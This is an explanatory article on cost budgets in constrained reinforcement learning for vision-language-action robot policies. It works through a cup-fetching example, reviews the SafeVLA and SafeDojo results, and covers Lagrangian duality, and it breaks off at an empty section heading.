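# Infeasible cost budgets and genuine conflicts between robot task goals and safety

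## What it means for a cost budget to be infeasible

A cost budget is a limit on how much harm a robot may do, on average, while it carries out its tasks. Engineers who train robots by trial and error set such limits because a robot rewarded only for finishing can learn any route that finishes, even one that breaks things along the way. Sometimes the limit doesn't reduce performance, because a safe way of doing the job exists and training finds it. Sometimes the trained robot keeps to the limit but does the job less often than before. There may be a safe way of succeeding that training missed, in which case more training could find it. Or the room and the robot's arm may not allow one, in which case more training cannot produce it, and whoever wants the budget kept must accept the failures.

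The robots discussed here run on vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which are neural networks that map camera images and an instruction in ordinary language to robot actions. In the usual design, a visual encoder turns the images into features, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the motor commands (Li, Yin and colleagues, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, 2026). Most of these policies first learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. They can then be trained with reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts, receives a score and adjusts. The cost budget applies at this second stage.

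A household robot is told to "fetch the cup". An episode is one attempt, which starts with the instruction and ends when the robot delivers the cup or runs out of time. The reward is 1 if the cup arrives and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is the success rate. The cost is the number of steps in the episode on which the robot breaks a safety rule, for example by touching a glass. The budget, b, caps the expected cost. Reward and cost stay separate because neither can replace the other. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training VLA policies inside a learned video simulator, points out that a robot may make progress on its task while causing unsafe contact, or avoid every collision and never complete the task.

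### The constrained problem

The standard mathematical form of this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r, a cost function c and the budget b. A policy π assigns probabilities to actions. The problem is to find

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le b,$$

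where $J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t r_t]$ is the expected total reward of an episode and $J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t c_t]$ its expected total cost. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses this plain sum over an episode. Many other papers discount, multiplying whatever happens t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ a little below 1. The plain sum applies below unless discounting comes up by name. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, apply the same scheme to a simulated robot that finds and picks up household objects on instruction.

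Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define the feasible policy set as the policies that satisfy the constraint, and assume that this set is not empty. This assumption is weaker than it looks, because a policy belongs to the set if it keeps its cost within the budget, whether or not it fetches the cup.

So two quantities are needed. The *minimum cost* is the lowest expected cost that any policy can reach, whether or not it completes the task:

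$$c_{\min}=\min_\pi J_C(\pi).$$

The *minimum cost of success* at rate p is the lowest expected cost at which a policy succeeds at least that often:

$$m(p)=\min\{J_C(\pi): \text{success rate of }\pi\ge p\}.$$

Requiring a higher success rate never adds policies to choose from, so m(p) never falls as p rises, and m(0) is the minimum cost. The curve is also convex, meaning that each further gain in success adds at least as much cost as an equal gain before it. This is because the robot can choose at random between two policies at the start of each episode. Its success rate and cost then lie on the straight line between those of the two policies, and the best policy with at least that success rate has no higher cost.

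For a small, fully known world, a computer can calculate the minimum cost and m(p) exactly. Kushwaha and colleagues set out a method that describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which is how often the robot is in state s and takes action a under that policy. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these frequencies, and so are the conditions that make the frequencies consistent with the dynamics. Minimising expected cost under those conditions gives the minimum cost, and adding a linear condition on success gives m(p). *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines a problem as infeasible when no occupancy measure that the dynamics permit satisfies the constraints.

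Full success, written p*, is the highest success rate that any policy can reach when no budget applies. It may be below 1 if some cups are out of reach. A budget falls into one of three ranges.

- If b < c_min, the budget is *infeasible*. No policy meets it, however little the policy accomplishes.
- If c_min ≤ b < m(p*), there is a *genuine conflict*. Some policy meets the budget, but only by giving up success that would be reachable without it.
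- If b ≥ m(p*), some policy meets the budget at full success, and any success lost in training is *avoidable*.

Some of the loss in the middle range can also be avoidable. A genuine conflict limits the success rate a policy can achieve, but a badly trained policy can still fall well below that limit.

### Why strictly infeasible budgets are rare in robot tasks

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a household robot can usually stand still. If it never moves, it touches no glasses and its cost is close to zero, so almost any budget is formally feasible.

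However, a policy can fail at its task and still incur a high cost. Zhang and colleagues tested several policies in scenes with novel goals and unfamiliar instructions, where success fell to nearly zero. Their own policy, trained under a cost limit, averaged a cost of 2.20 there, while a policy trained only for task success averaged 71.68, partly because it collided repeatedly without making progress. Failing at low cost was therefore possible in those scenes, but only some training methods had produced policies that did so.

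In some exceptions, standing still incurs a cost. The arm may start the episode resting against a shelf, a person may walk into the robot, or the robot may be holding a full tray that it cannot put down. Suppose the robot starts in contact in one scene out of ten and needs two steps to back away. The minimum cost is then 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so a budget of 0.1 is infeasible for every policy. Such budgets look like specification errors, and subtracting the unavoidable cost would usually fix them. Budgets in the middle range are a harder problem, because they pass a test of formal feasibility but the robot still leaves the cup on the shelf.

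### The cup example

Suppose the robot works in many kitchens. In 70% of scenes, the route to the cup is clear, and a careful robot retrieves the cup at no cost. In the other 30%, glasses stand in the way, and the least harmful successful retrieval has a cost of 5. Standing still has a cost of 0 in every scene, so the minimum cost is 0.

A sensible robot fetches every cup in the clear scenes, since that is free. What remains is how often to go ahead in the blocked ones. Let q be the share of blocked scenes in which it does. Then

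- expected cost = 0.3 × 5 × q = 1.5q,
- success rate = 0.7 + 0.3q.

A budget of b allows q to be as large as b/1.5. Substituting this gives a best success rate of 0.7 + 0.3b/1.5, or

$$0.7+\frac{b}{5}\quad\text{for } b\le 1.5,\qquad 1\quad\text{for } b>1.5.$$

Conversely, the minimum cost of achieving a success rate p is 0 up to p = 0.7 and 5(p − 0.7) above that, so full success requires a budget of 1.5. Every non-negative budget below 1.5 is therefore a genuine conflict. With b = 0.5, the robot can go ahead in a third of the blocked scenes and succeed 80% of the time. Each further success uses 5 units of budget, and this rate also determines where the Lagrange multiplier (the weight on cost in training) should settle.

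Suppose a trained policy meets the budget of 0.5 but fetches the cup in only 60% of episodes. The budget causes the drop from 100% to 80%, which no algorithm can recover, but a better policy could avoid the further drop to 60%. If the budget were 1.5, the entire 40-point shortfall would be avoidable. Separating avoidable from unavoidable loss therefore requires the curve of the best achievable success rate at each budget, as well as the policy's own success rate.

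### A limit on the average and a limit on every episode

If a limit of 0.5 on the cost of every episode replaces the budget on expected cost, the robot can still succeed in clear scenes. In a blocked scene, success costs at least 5, so the robot must always leave the cup where it is. The best achievable success rate therefore drops from 0.8 to 0.7.

| Limit | Best success, limit on the average | Best success, limit on every episode |
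|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The extra 0.1 in success rate at a limit of 0.5 comes from pooling. The budget limits expected cost, so any part of the 0.5 allowance that one episode doesn't use is available to others. The clear scenes need none of theirs, which frees 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, enough for 7 more successes in every 100 episodes. The blocked scenes' own allowance, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, covers the other 3 if the robot concentrates it on a few attempts.

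Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, found the same thing in language models and named it "safety compensation". Their smallest example has two prompts. The answer to one has a cost of −10 and the answer to the other a cost of 5, where any cost above 0 counts as unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint even though one of its two answers is unsafe. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already under the threshold, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the expected constraint did not make it safer. The effect is milder for robots because their costs cannot go below zero, so a clear kitchen can offset costs elsewhere only by its unused allowance. Peng and colleagues' remedy is to penalise each unsafe answer without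 letting safe ones offset it.

A third kind of limit falls between these two. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require the expected future cost to stay within a bound after every history the robot may reach. Their example is a robot that arrives in a crowded area or a narrow passage near people, where a bound on the average cost from the start of the run gives little protection. In the cup example, a bound of 0.5 that applies just after the robot has seen its scene lets it attempt one blocked retrieval in ten (0.1 × 5 = 0.5), for a success rate of 0.73. If the bound also holds at every later moment, the robot can never commit to a blocked retrieval, because its expected future cost would then be 5.

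The kind of limit can change which action is best even when average costs are equal. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) compares an action that always costs 0.5 with one that sometimes costs nothing and sometimes costs more, averaging 0.5. Both are allowed under an expected budget of 0.5, and a learner built for that budget settles on the variable one. If the episode ends as soon as its cost exceeds 0.5, the steady action is better. A second example in the paper shows that the right action can also depend on how much budget the robot has left. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) formalizes this by assigning each action in each state a minimal budget, the least the robot must have left to take that action and still be certain of staying within the limit. A policy is feasible exactly when it never takes an action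 whose minimal budget exceeds what remains. The minimal budget is 5 for the cup behind the glasses and 0 for standing still.

Published results can mix expected budgets with per-episode limits. *SafeDojo* trains against an expected budget, but its reported metrics include a safe-success rate, which counts an episode only if the robot completes the task without any collisions. This is equivalent to a per-episode limit of zero. In the cup example, no policy can achieve a safe-success rate above 0.7. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the success rate from 0.8 to 1 but doesn't change the safe-success rate.

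The right kind of limit depends on whether care in one place can make up for harm in another. Scuffs on skirting boards can probably be averaged. Kushwaha and colleagues give a robot's joint torque limits as a case where averaging is inappropriate, since exceeding a limit once may cause irreversible damage.

### What feasibility is relative to

The cost of 5 for a blocked retrieval depends on the robot as well as the kitchen. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a motion feasible for one arm may be out of reach for another. If the robot had a longer arm that could reach over the glasses, the cost would fall to 0 and the conflict would disappear. The minimum cost also depends on which actions are permitted, so it differs between a robot that may first move the glasses aside and one that may only reach.

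The achievable success rate also depends on the robot's sensors. The calculation above assumed that the robot can tell a blocked scene from a clear one. If its camera cannot see the glasses and it learns nothing useful on the way, it must go ahead with the same probability q in every scene. This gives a success rate of q at a cost of 1.5q, so the budget of 0.5 allows a success rate of one third, compared with 0.8 for the robot that can see the glasses. The loss is genuine if the robot's sensors are fixed, but its owner could avoid it by fitting a second camera. Anyone claiming that a conflict is genuine should therefore state what they are holding fixed.

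The class of policies is another such choice. At a budget of 0.5 the best policy in the cup example has to randomise, going ahead in one blocked scene out of three. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) studies policies that may not randomise, and its algorithm returns "infeasible" when no policy of that kind meets the budget. If all blocked scenes look alike, a deterministic robot must attempt all of them or none, and it is stuck at 0.7 for any budget below 1.5. (Real kitchens differ in a thousand details, so a deterministic network could pick out roughly a third of them by some irrelevant feature, and the restriction would then cost little.)

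Memory can matter as well. In an ordinary finite CMDP, a policy that depends only on the current state is enough, but Gan and Mandal show that this fails under their stricter constraint. In their example, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and moves to the same third state, where one action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The bound permits that cost from one starting state but allows no cost from the other. An agent that remembers where it started collects the reward half the time, while one that does not remember can never collect it. For a VLA policy, the policy class is whatever the network can represent given its images and memory, and the minimum cost over that class may be well above the minimum over all possible controllers.

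Whether a budget creates a genuine conflict also depends on the set of scenes over which cost is averaged. If 10% of scenes are blocked, full success has an average cost of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the budget that previously created a genuine conflict no longer limits success. If half are blocked, the average cost of full success rises to 2.5, and the same budget allows a success rate of only 0.6, even though the robot and the difficulty of each kitchen are unchanged. A budget therefore carries over from one benchmark to another, or from a benchmark to a house, only if the mix of scenes stays the same.

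A VLA policy's expected cost is usually also averaged over instructions, which can hide a conflict. Suppose half the instructions ask for the cup and half ask for a towel that the robot can always fetch at zero cost. Full success on both then has an average cost of 0.75. A pooled budget of 0.75 therefore shows no conflict, even though the cup episodes alone average 1.5, twice the budget. Someone who wants to protect the glasses would do better to set a separate budget for each instruction, which would reveal the conflict.

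The definition of cost can move the boundary just as far. If the charge is 1 for each episode with any contact, instead of 1 for each step of contact, a blocked retrieval costs 1. Full success then costs 0.3, well within a budget of 0.5. *SafeDojo* sets a budget of 0.2 on the average of the sixteen highest contact probabilities that its model predicts along an imagined trajectory. That 0.2 is not a number of collisions, so it cannot be compared with a budget of 0.2 elsewhere.

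It also matters whether failed episodes count toward the average cost. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, give an example in which a safe route always reaches the goal, at a cost of 20. A risky route reaches it with probability 0.4, at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails early at a cost of 5 plus a penalty of 10. Its average is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 15 = 19. The risky route has the lower average, even though it fails more often and costs more when it succeeds, because each failure costs only 15. Roche and colleagues therefore require a minimum success rate and measure cost over successful episodes only. Planning research has used both conventions for some time. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes one criterion that ignores the cost of runs that miss the target and another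 that counts it up to the point where the target becomes unreachable. The minimum cost of success, as defined above, counts every episode, including failures. For the robot that succeeds 80% of the time on a budget of 0.5, the average over successful episodes alone would be 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

Discounting makes late harm look small. With γ = 0.99, a robot that waits 110 steps in each blocked scene before pushing through the glasses has its damage multiplied by about 0.33. The discounted cost of full success is then just under 0.5 instead of 1.5, so the robot meets a discounted budget of 0.5 while breaking exactly as much as before. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) shows that when an agent must reach its goal but may take as long as it likes, there may be no best policy, because each further delay lowers the discounted cost. A time limit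 on episodes rules out this extreme case, but discounted and undiscounted costs still differ in practice. Zhang and colleagues state their constraint on discounted cost but report the undiscounted sum, so a reader cannot check whether the budget was met by comparing it with the published figure.

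## The view that most conflict is a training fault

If a robot is rewarded only for finishing, its collisions are weak evidence of what the task requires. On this view, most rooms offer several ways to reach a target such as a cup, at least one of them harmless, and frequent collisions or a drop in success usually mean that training settled on a bad one. Collisions also tend to hinder the task, since they use up steps and can knock the target out of reach, so a more careful policy may finish more often.

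The main evidence for this view is SafeVLA, the policy that Zhang and colleagues trained under a cost budget. *SafeDojo* adds a second case. Neither paper claims that conflicts never occur, and *SafeDojo* calls task progress and collision avoidance "inherently conflicting objectives". The strong form of the view is an inference from their results.

### The Safety-CHORES tasks

Zhang and colleagues built Safety-CHORES, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. In object navigation, the robot drives through several rooms to a named object. In picking up, it starts in front of a surface and lifts a named object from it. Fetching combines the two. An episode fails if it runs past 600 steps. The tests use houses that the robot never saw in training, with 200 for navigation, 171 for picking up and 172 for fetching.

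The cost counts five types of violation:

- *Corners*: the robot collides or gets stuck in a tight space.
- *Blind spots*: it hits something that it saw earlier but that has since left its view.
- *Fragile collections*: while handling one object, it disturbs others packed closely around it.
- *Critical points*: it brings down something precariously placed, such as a knife on a table edge.
- *Dangerous equipment*: it touches an item that it should never touch, such as a lit stove.

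Corner and dangerous-equipment violations add a cost of 1 on every step where they occur. The other three types develop over several steps, and each adds a cost of 1 on the last step.

Most of these violations involve damage done on the way to the target, which a robot can usually avoid, for example by driving around a stove. The choice of violations therefore makes it likely that a safe solution exists. Fragile collections are the main exception, because the target may stand so close to its neighbours that the robot cannot grasp it without disturbing them.

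### Lower cost without lower success

All the policies in the main comparison start from SPOC, a policy that learned by imitating demonstrations. FLaRe trains it further by reinforcement learning, for task success alone. A variant, FLaRe-RS, subtracts the cost from the reward at a fixed weight. SafeVLA weights the cost by a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Both FLaRe versions trained for at least as many steps as SafeVLA, so extra training doesn't explain SafeVLA's results.

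| Policy | Object navigation | Picking up | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC (imitation only) | 0.430 at cost 13.504 | 0.860 at cost 10.288 | 0.140 at cost 13.970 |
| FLaRe (task only) | 0.822 at cost 12.356 | 0.912 at cost 7.076 | 0.605 at cost 43.364 |
| FLaRe-RS (fixed penalty) | 0.750 at cost 4.755 | 0.918 at cost 7.496 | 0.450 at cost 18.190 |
| SafeVLA (cost budget) | 0.865 at cost 1.854 | 0.928 at cost 0.372 | 0.637 at cost 8.084 |

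The fixed penalty lowered success by 15 points on fetching and 7 on navigation, and both losses were avoidable. On fetching, FLaRe raised success from 14% to about 60%, and the cost tripled. The fixed penalty then more than halved the cost but lost the 15 points. SafeVLA has a higher success rate than either, at less than half the cost of the fixed penalty. Someone who saw only the first three rows would probably conclude that safety and success conflict.

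The fixed penalty's weight may have been a poor choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried four weights on navigation, from 0.01 to 10. No weight that kept the cost within the budget matched SafeVLA's success rate.

It is less certain that SafeVLA succeeds more often than FLaRe. On navigation the gap is 4.3 points, with a standard error of roughly 3.6 points at 200 episodes per policy, and the gaps on the other two tasks are also within noise. The cost reductions of 81% to 95% are much too large to be noise. The argument depends only on the cautious reading that cost fell by a large factor and success did not fall noticeably.

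The headline figure in the abstract, where Zhang and colleagues report 83.58% less cost, compares the costs summed over the three tasks, so fetching dominates it. (Another table in the paper puts SafeVLA's fetching cost at 8.984, but only 8.084 reproduces the headline.)

Two further experiments keep the test houses the same and change something else. In one, Zhang and colleagues ran the same constrained training in simplified one-room scenes without the risky features. On the usual navigation test, the resulting policy succeeded 64.5% of the time at a cost of 5.01. Its success rate was 22 points lower than SafeVLA's because of the scenes it was trained in, since both used the same algorithm.

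In the other test, they changed the colours of walls, floors and doors after the policy was trained. Success on navigation fell to 80.4% and cost rose to 3.095, above the budget of 2.32. Repainting a wall doesn't block a route, so the minimum cost of success should be the same as before, unless the new colours hide obstacles from the camera. These worse results look like a failure of perception.

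The result also held for other starting policies. Zhang and colleagues applied their training to four other navigation models and tested them on three other sets of simulated homes (iTHOR, ProcTHOR and RoboTHOR). Cost fell in all twelve comparisons, by between 3.5 and 13.2. In the eight comparisons on ProcTHOR and RoboTHOR, success rose in four and fell in four, and the largest fall was 2.1 points.

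Zhang and colleagues' project page illustrates the averages with two recorded episodes in the same house. A robot without safety training has to find and hold a bowl. It pushes a cooler across the floor, catches on a bathtub, scatters some billiard balls and repeatedly jams its arm against a drawer, but still completes the task. SafeVLA gets the bowl without incident. The SafeVLA episode is a *witness*, a recorded or planned episode that completes the task within the budget. It proves that a safe solution exists in that house, but not that one exists in any other.

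### What the budget rule says about feasibility

Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20% of the cost at which FLaRe's training converged. On navigation that cost was 11.5982, so the budget was about 2.32. This is a reasonable way to require a large improvement, but it bases the budget on an unsafe policy's cost rather than on the lowest cost at which the robot can complete the task.

The cup example from the previous section shows the difference. Full success there has an average cost of 1.5. If a careless robot averages 10, the 20% rule gives a budget of 2, and there is no conflict. If it averages only 5 in the same kitchen, the rule gives a budget of 1, and the best achievable success rate is 0.9. The rule is therefore more likely to produce a genuine conflict when the reference policy is less careless.

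For navigation, training found a policy that stayed within the budget of 2.32 and had a success rate of 86.5%. Nobody could have known from the rule that such a policy existed.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the percentage:

| Share of FLaRe's converged cost | Budget | Success | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.16 | 0.822 | 1.162 |
| 20% | 2.32 | 0.865 | 1.854 |
| 50% | 5.80 | 0.868 | 5.909 |

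They say that an excessively strict threshold such as 10% "might slightly impact" success. The strictest policy still matches FLaRe's success rate at less than a tenth of its cost, which strongly supports the training-fault view. But its success rate is 4.3 points lower than at the 20% budget, and it would be useful to know whether that drop was avoidable.

We can't tell from the data whether the loss is avoidable. It is avoidable if some policy succeeds 86.5% of the time at a cost of 1.16 or less. The 20% run reached 86.5% at a cost of 1.854, so the minimum cost of that success rate is at most 1.854. The minimum could be 0.5, which would mean that training at the 10% budget missed a better policy, or 1.8, which would mean that at least part of the drop is unavoidable. A trained policy gives only an upper bound on the minimum cost, and showing that a loss is unavoidable requires a lower bound.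 The drop may also be noise, since 4.3 points is again little more than one standard error.

The measured costs are unreliable estimates of the minimum, as the 50% row shows. That policy incurred three times the cost of the 20% policy for 0.3 points more success. A Lagrange multiplier pushes cost down only until it reaches the budget, so the measured cost of 5.909 mostly reflects the chosen budget, and the same may be true of 1.162.

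### Low cost on tasks the robot cannot complete

The test with novel goals and unfamiliar instructions separates safety from success more directly. SafeVLA averaged a cost of 2.20, SPOC 14.63 and FLaRe 71.68, and none of the three succeeded in more than 9% of episodes. According to Zhang and colleagues, SafeVLA tends to explore cautiously for a while, then largely stops moving if it finds no way to carry out the instruction. FLaRe keeps trying, and one of the failures recorded on the project page shows the unconstrained robot wedged in a hallway corner, repeatedly colliding with the furniture.

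This is good evidence that FLaRe's costs were unnecessary, because they didn't produce any success. But SafeVLA's cost of 2.20 would have met the navigation budget of 2.32 even though the policy failed more than nine times in ten. The test therefore shows that the minimum cost is low, but it doesn't measure the minimum cost of success. If a task has a genuine conflict, a policy that stays within the budget by stopping early will show the same low cost and frequent failure.

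It would help to know how often SafeVLA gives up in the ordinary tests, where it fails in 36% of fetching episodes. Some of those failures could come from the same caution, but FLaRe, which has no cost budget, fails in nearly 40%, so caution is unlikely to be the main cause.

### Are safety and success decoupled?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that SafeVLA's learned safety is "largely decoupled from task success". Their evidence is the correlation between an episode's cost and whether it succeeded. For FLaRe it is negative and clearly significant, so its costly episodes are more often failures. For SafeVLA the correlation is −0.179, with a p-value of 0.0136. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least this strong if there were really none.)

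That result counts as "no correlation" only at the 1% level. At the more usual 5% level, cost and success are significantly correlated. Even a nonsignificant result would not show that there is no correlation. If the test used the 200 navigation episodes, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.31 to −0.04. The correlation is weak, accounting for about 3% of the variation, so "largely decoupled" is a defensible description of its size, but the project page's "independent of task success" is too strong.

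The negative correlation arguably supports the training-fault view more than independence would, since safer episodes succeed slightly more often. However, a correlation across episodes is poor evidence for or against conflict. Cluttered houses cause both more collisions and more failures, which produces a negative correlation regardless of the budget.

In the cup example with a budget of 0.5, the robot succeeds in 80% of episodes, and all its cost comes from successes in blocked scenes. The correlation between cost and success is then about +0.17. Suppose the robot also bumps a shelf once in every failed episode. Failures now have a cost of 1 each, while successes still average 0.625, so the correlation turns negative. The conflict over the glasses hasn't changed, because full success would still require a budget of 1.5. Measuring that conflict would require comparing success in the same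 scenes under different budgets.

### SafeDojo

*SafeDojo* trains a policy for a tabletop robot arm without letting it collide with anything real. From a camera image and an instruction, the policy proposes 16 candidate runs, and a video model generates what the camera would see in each, eight steps at a time. One network scores the generated frames for task success, and another estimates the probability of contact at each step. The method then compares the 16 runs with each other. It standardises reward and cost separately within the group, and the policy learns from the reward score minus η times the cost score. Here η is the Lagrange multiplier, which changes after each update according to

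$$\eta \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \eta + 0.05\,(\bar c - 0.2)\bigr),$$

where c̄ is the average predicted cost of the group and 0.2 is the budget.

The tests use SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with an obstacle on the table. At Level I the obstacle is near the target, and at Level II it is farther away but in the arm's path. None of the policies trained on the Level II arrangement. As before, a run counts as a safe success only if there is no contact with the obstacle.

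| Policy | Level I success | Level I safe success | Level II success | Level II safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (imitation only) | 52.12% | 39.00% | 52.12% | 43.38% |
| PPO (task only) | 54.12% | 39.88% | 52.12% | 43.25% |
| WMPO (task only, video model) | 60.62% | 44.88% | 55.75% | 46.12% |
| SafeVLA | 54.25% | 45.00% | 56.50% | 49.50% |
| SafeDojo | 64.50% | 53.25% | 57.00% | 49.62% |

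SafeDojo has the highest average on all four measures, though its lead over SafeVLA at Level II is negligible. The comparison with WMPO is the most informative, because both methods train inside a video model and produce a separate policy for each task. SafeDojo adds the cost signal, and at Level I its success rate is about 4 points higher than WMPO's and its safe success rate about 8 points higher. The SafeVLA result is also useful because a different group applied the method to a different robot. Compared with PPO, it raised safe success by 5 points with no loss of success.

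The SafeDojo paper attributes the joint improvement to the effects of collisions in these tasks. Contact can block the arm, loosen its grasp or push the target away, so an apparent shortcut often ends in failure. In 50 trials per method on a real arm, SafeDojo completed 76% of tasks, and 70% without contact. The best policy trained for success alone completed 66%, but touched the obstacle in two thirds of those successes.

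The clearest evidence for a training fault is a sensitivity test on a single task in which only the starting value of η changed. The policy succeeded in 46% of episodes when η started at 0.1, 74% at 0.2 and 36% at 0.6. The safe success rates were 38%, 58% and 26%, respectively. The arm, the obstacle and the budget stayed the same, so the achievable success rate did too. Starting η at 0.6 therefore caused an avoidable loss of at least 32 percentage points in safe success.

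The starting value of η may matter so much because the update rule changes it slowly. The chosen policy's average predicted cost was 0.101, well under the budget, and at that level each update lowers η by only about 0.005. Training lasts between 20 and 100 updates, so a bad starting value may persist for most of it.

An apparent trade-off in the same paper disappears with a different starting value. In runs that started from 0.3, the full method had a success rate of 60% and a safe-success rate of 48%, while a version without the adaptive multiplier had 68% and 46%. The paper describes this as a trade-off between completing the task and completing it safely, but the run that started from 0.2 beat both versions on both measures.

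SafeDojo is weaker evidence about budgets themselves. The chosen policy left about half of its budget unused, so by then the budget was no longer limiting it, and the experiment can't show how much a stricter budget would reduce success. SafeDojo also warns that meeting a budget on predicted contact does not establish that the robot meets the original constraint once deployed.

Together, the two papers show that many losses that seemed necessary for safety were avoidable, because someone trained a policy without them. This kind of evidence can't show that no genuine conflicts remain, and SafeDojo's task-by-task results include some candidates. In one Level I task, the arm must put a can of soup and a box of cream cheese into a basket. PPO completes the task in 72% of episodes, but completes it without touching the obstacle in only 14%. The highest rate of safe success among the seven methods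 tested is only 40%, achieved by a filter that corrects the robot's actions as it moves. There may be a route around the obstacle that none of the seven found, or the obstacle may leave room for one in only some of the layouts. Another training run would settle the question only if it succeeded, because a failure would be consistent with both explanations.

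## The view that some budgets cannot be met, and the signs in training

Theorems about constrained training assume feasibility, meaning that some policy meets the budget, and many assume that one meets it with room to spare. Somebody has to check this assumption. If no policy meets the budget, the theorems' guarantees don't apply, and an engineer who keeps adjusting the algorithm is looking for a policy that doesn't exist. Someone who thinks some budgets cannot be met can still agree that better training would help most robots, and object only to assuming so in advance. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* notes that little published work deals with constrained problems that have no solution.

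### The Lagrangian, step by step

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out the usual way of training under a budget. It merges reward and cost into one quantity, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-b),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between two steps.

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy on the reward r − λc. This is ordinary reinforcement learning.
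2. Measure the policy's cost, and change λ by a small step size times J_C − b, without letting it fall below zero.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint. Tessler and colleagues require the multiplier to change much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has nearly settled at one value before the next applies.

In the cup example, the robot always fetches the cup in clear kitchens because doing so has zero cost. Going ahead in a blocked kitchen brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 5, so the net gain is 1 − 5λ. The robot therefore does best to go ahead every time if λ is below 0.2 and never if λ is above 0.2.

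The highest value that L can take at a given λ is called the dual function, d(λ). With a budget of 0.5 it is

$$d(\lambda)=\begin{cases}1-\lambda & \text{for }\lambda\le 0.2,\\ 0.7+0.5\lambda & \text{for }\lambda\ge 0.2.\end{cases}$$

The lowest point of d is 0.8, at λ = 0.2. This equals the best success rate the budget allows, so the duality gap, the difference between the two, is zero. The gap matters because training with a multiplier searches for the lowest point of d. If that point were above the best success rate the budget allows, the multiplier found there could correspond to the wrong policy.

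The same calculation suggests why fixed penalties do badly. The robot's cost is 1.5 with any fixed weight below 0.2 and 0 with any weight above it, so no fixed weight reliably produces the 0.5 that the budget allows.

### Strict feasibility

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the gap is zero in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget (*Slater's condition*). Their proof uses the fact that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the budget, because the occupancy measures of any two policies can be mixed. For a budget that no policy can meet, they set the best achievable reward to minus infinity. They also show that a sufficiently flexible neural network loses almost nothing compared with the full set of policies.

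Slater's condition also limits how high the multiplier needs to go. Let π₀ be a policy with cost below the budget, let λ* be the multiplier at the lowest point of d, and let J_R* be the best reward within the budget. With no gap, d(λ*) equals J_R*, and d(λ*) is at least L(π₀, λ*). Rearranging gives

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J_R^*-J_R(\pi_0)}{b-J_C(\pi_0)}.$$

In the cup example, π₀ can be the policy that fetches only in clear kitchens, which has success 0.7 and zero cost. The bound is then (0.8 − 0.7)/0.5 = 0.2, the value at which the multiplier settles. As the budget approaches the minimum cost, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the bound can become very large. If the budget is below the minimum cost, no policy can serve as π₀ in the formula.

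*Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (Chiefari, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a learner that handles a stream of requests, as in online advertising. Its upper bound on the multipliers is inversely proportional to Slater's parameter, ρ, which is the safety margin of the most feasible policy. When an adversary picks the requests, the algorithm guarantees a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best possible reward, minus an error that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. That fraction is a third when ρ is 0.5 and about 9% when ρ is 0.1.

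A budget exactly equal to the minimum cost is feasible but fails Slater's condition. In a finite, fully known world this matters little, because when the limits are linear, *Operator Splitting* requires only that some policy meet them. For the cup with a budget of 0, the duality gap is still zero, but every λ of 0.2 or more is equally good, so the multiplier has no single value to converge to.

Tessler and colleagues prove that training converges to a policy within the limit, but they assume that every local minimum of the cost is feasible, which already implies that the budget can be met. The zero duality gap also depends on fixed dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the transition probabilities are uncertain and the policy is judged by its worst case. The gap in that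 example is positive, and it disappears when the uncertainty is removed. A robot that must stay within budget for every plausible friction of its gripper could face the same difficulty.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the zero duality gap that constrained reinforcement learning is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the fairly simple task of finding the best multipliers. However, no best multipliers exist when the budget is infeasible.

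### When the budget is below the minimum cost

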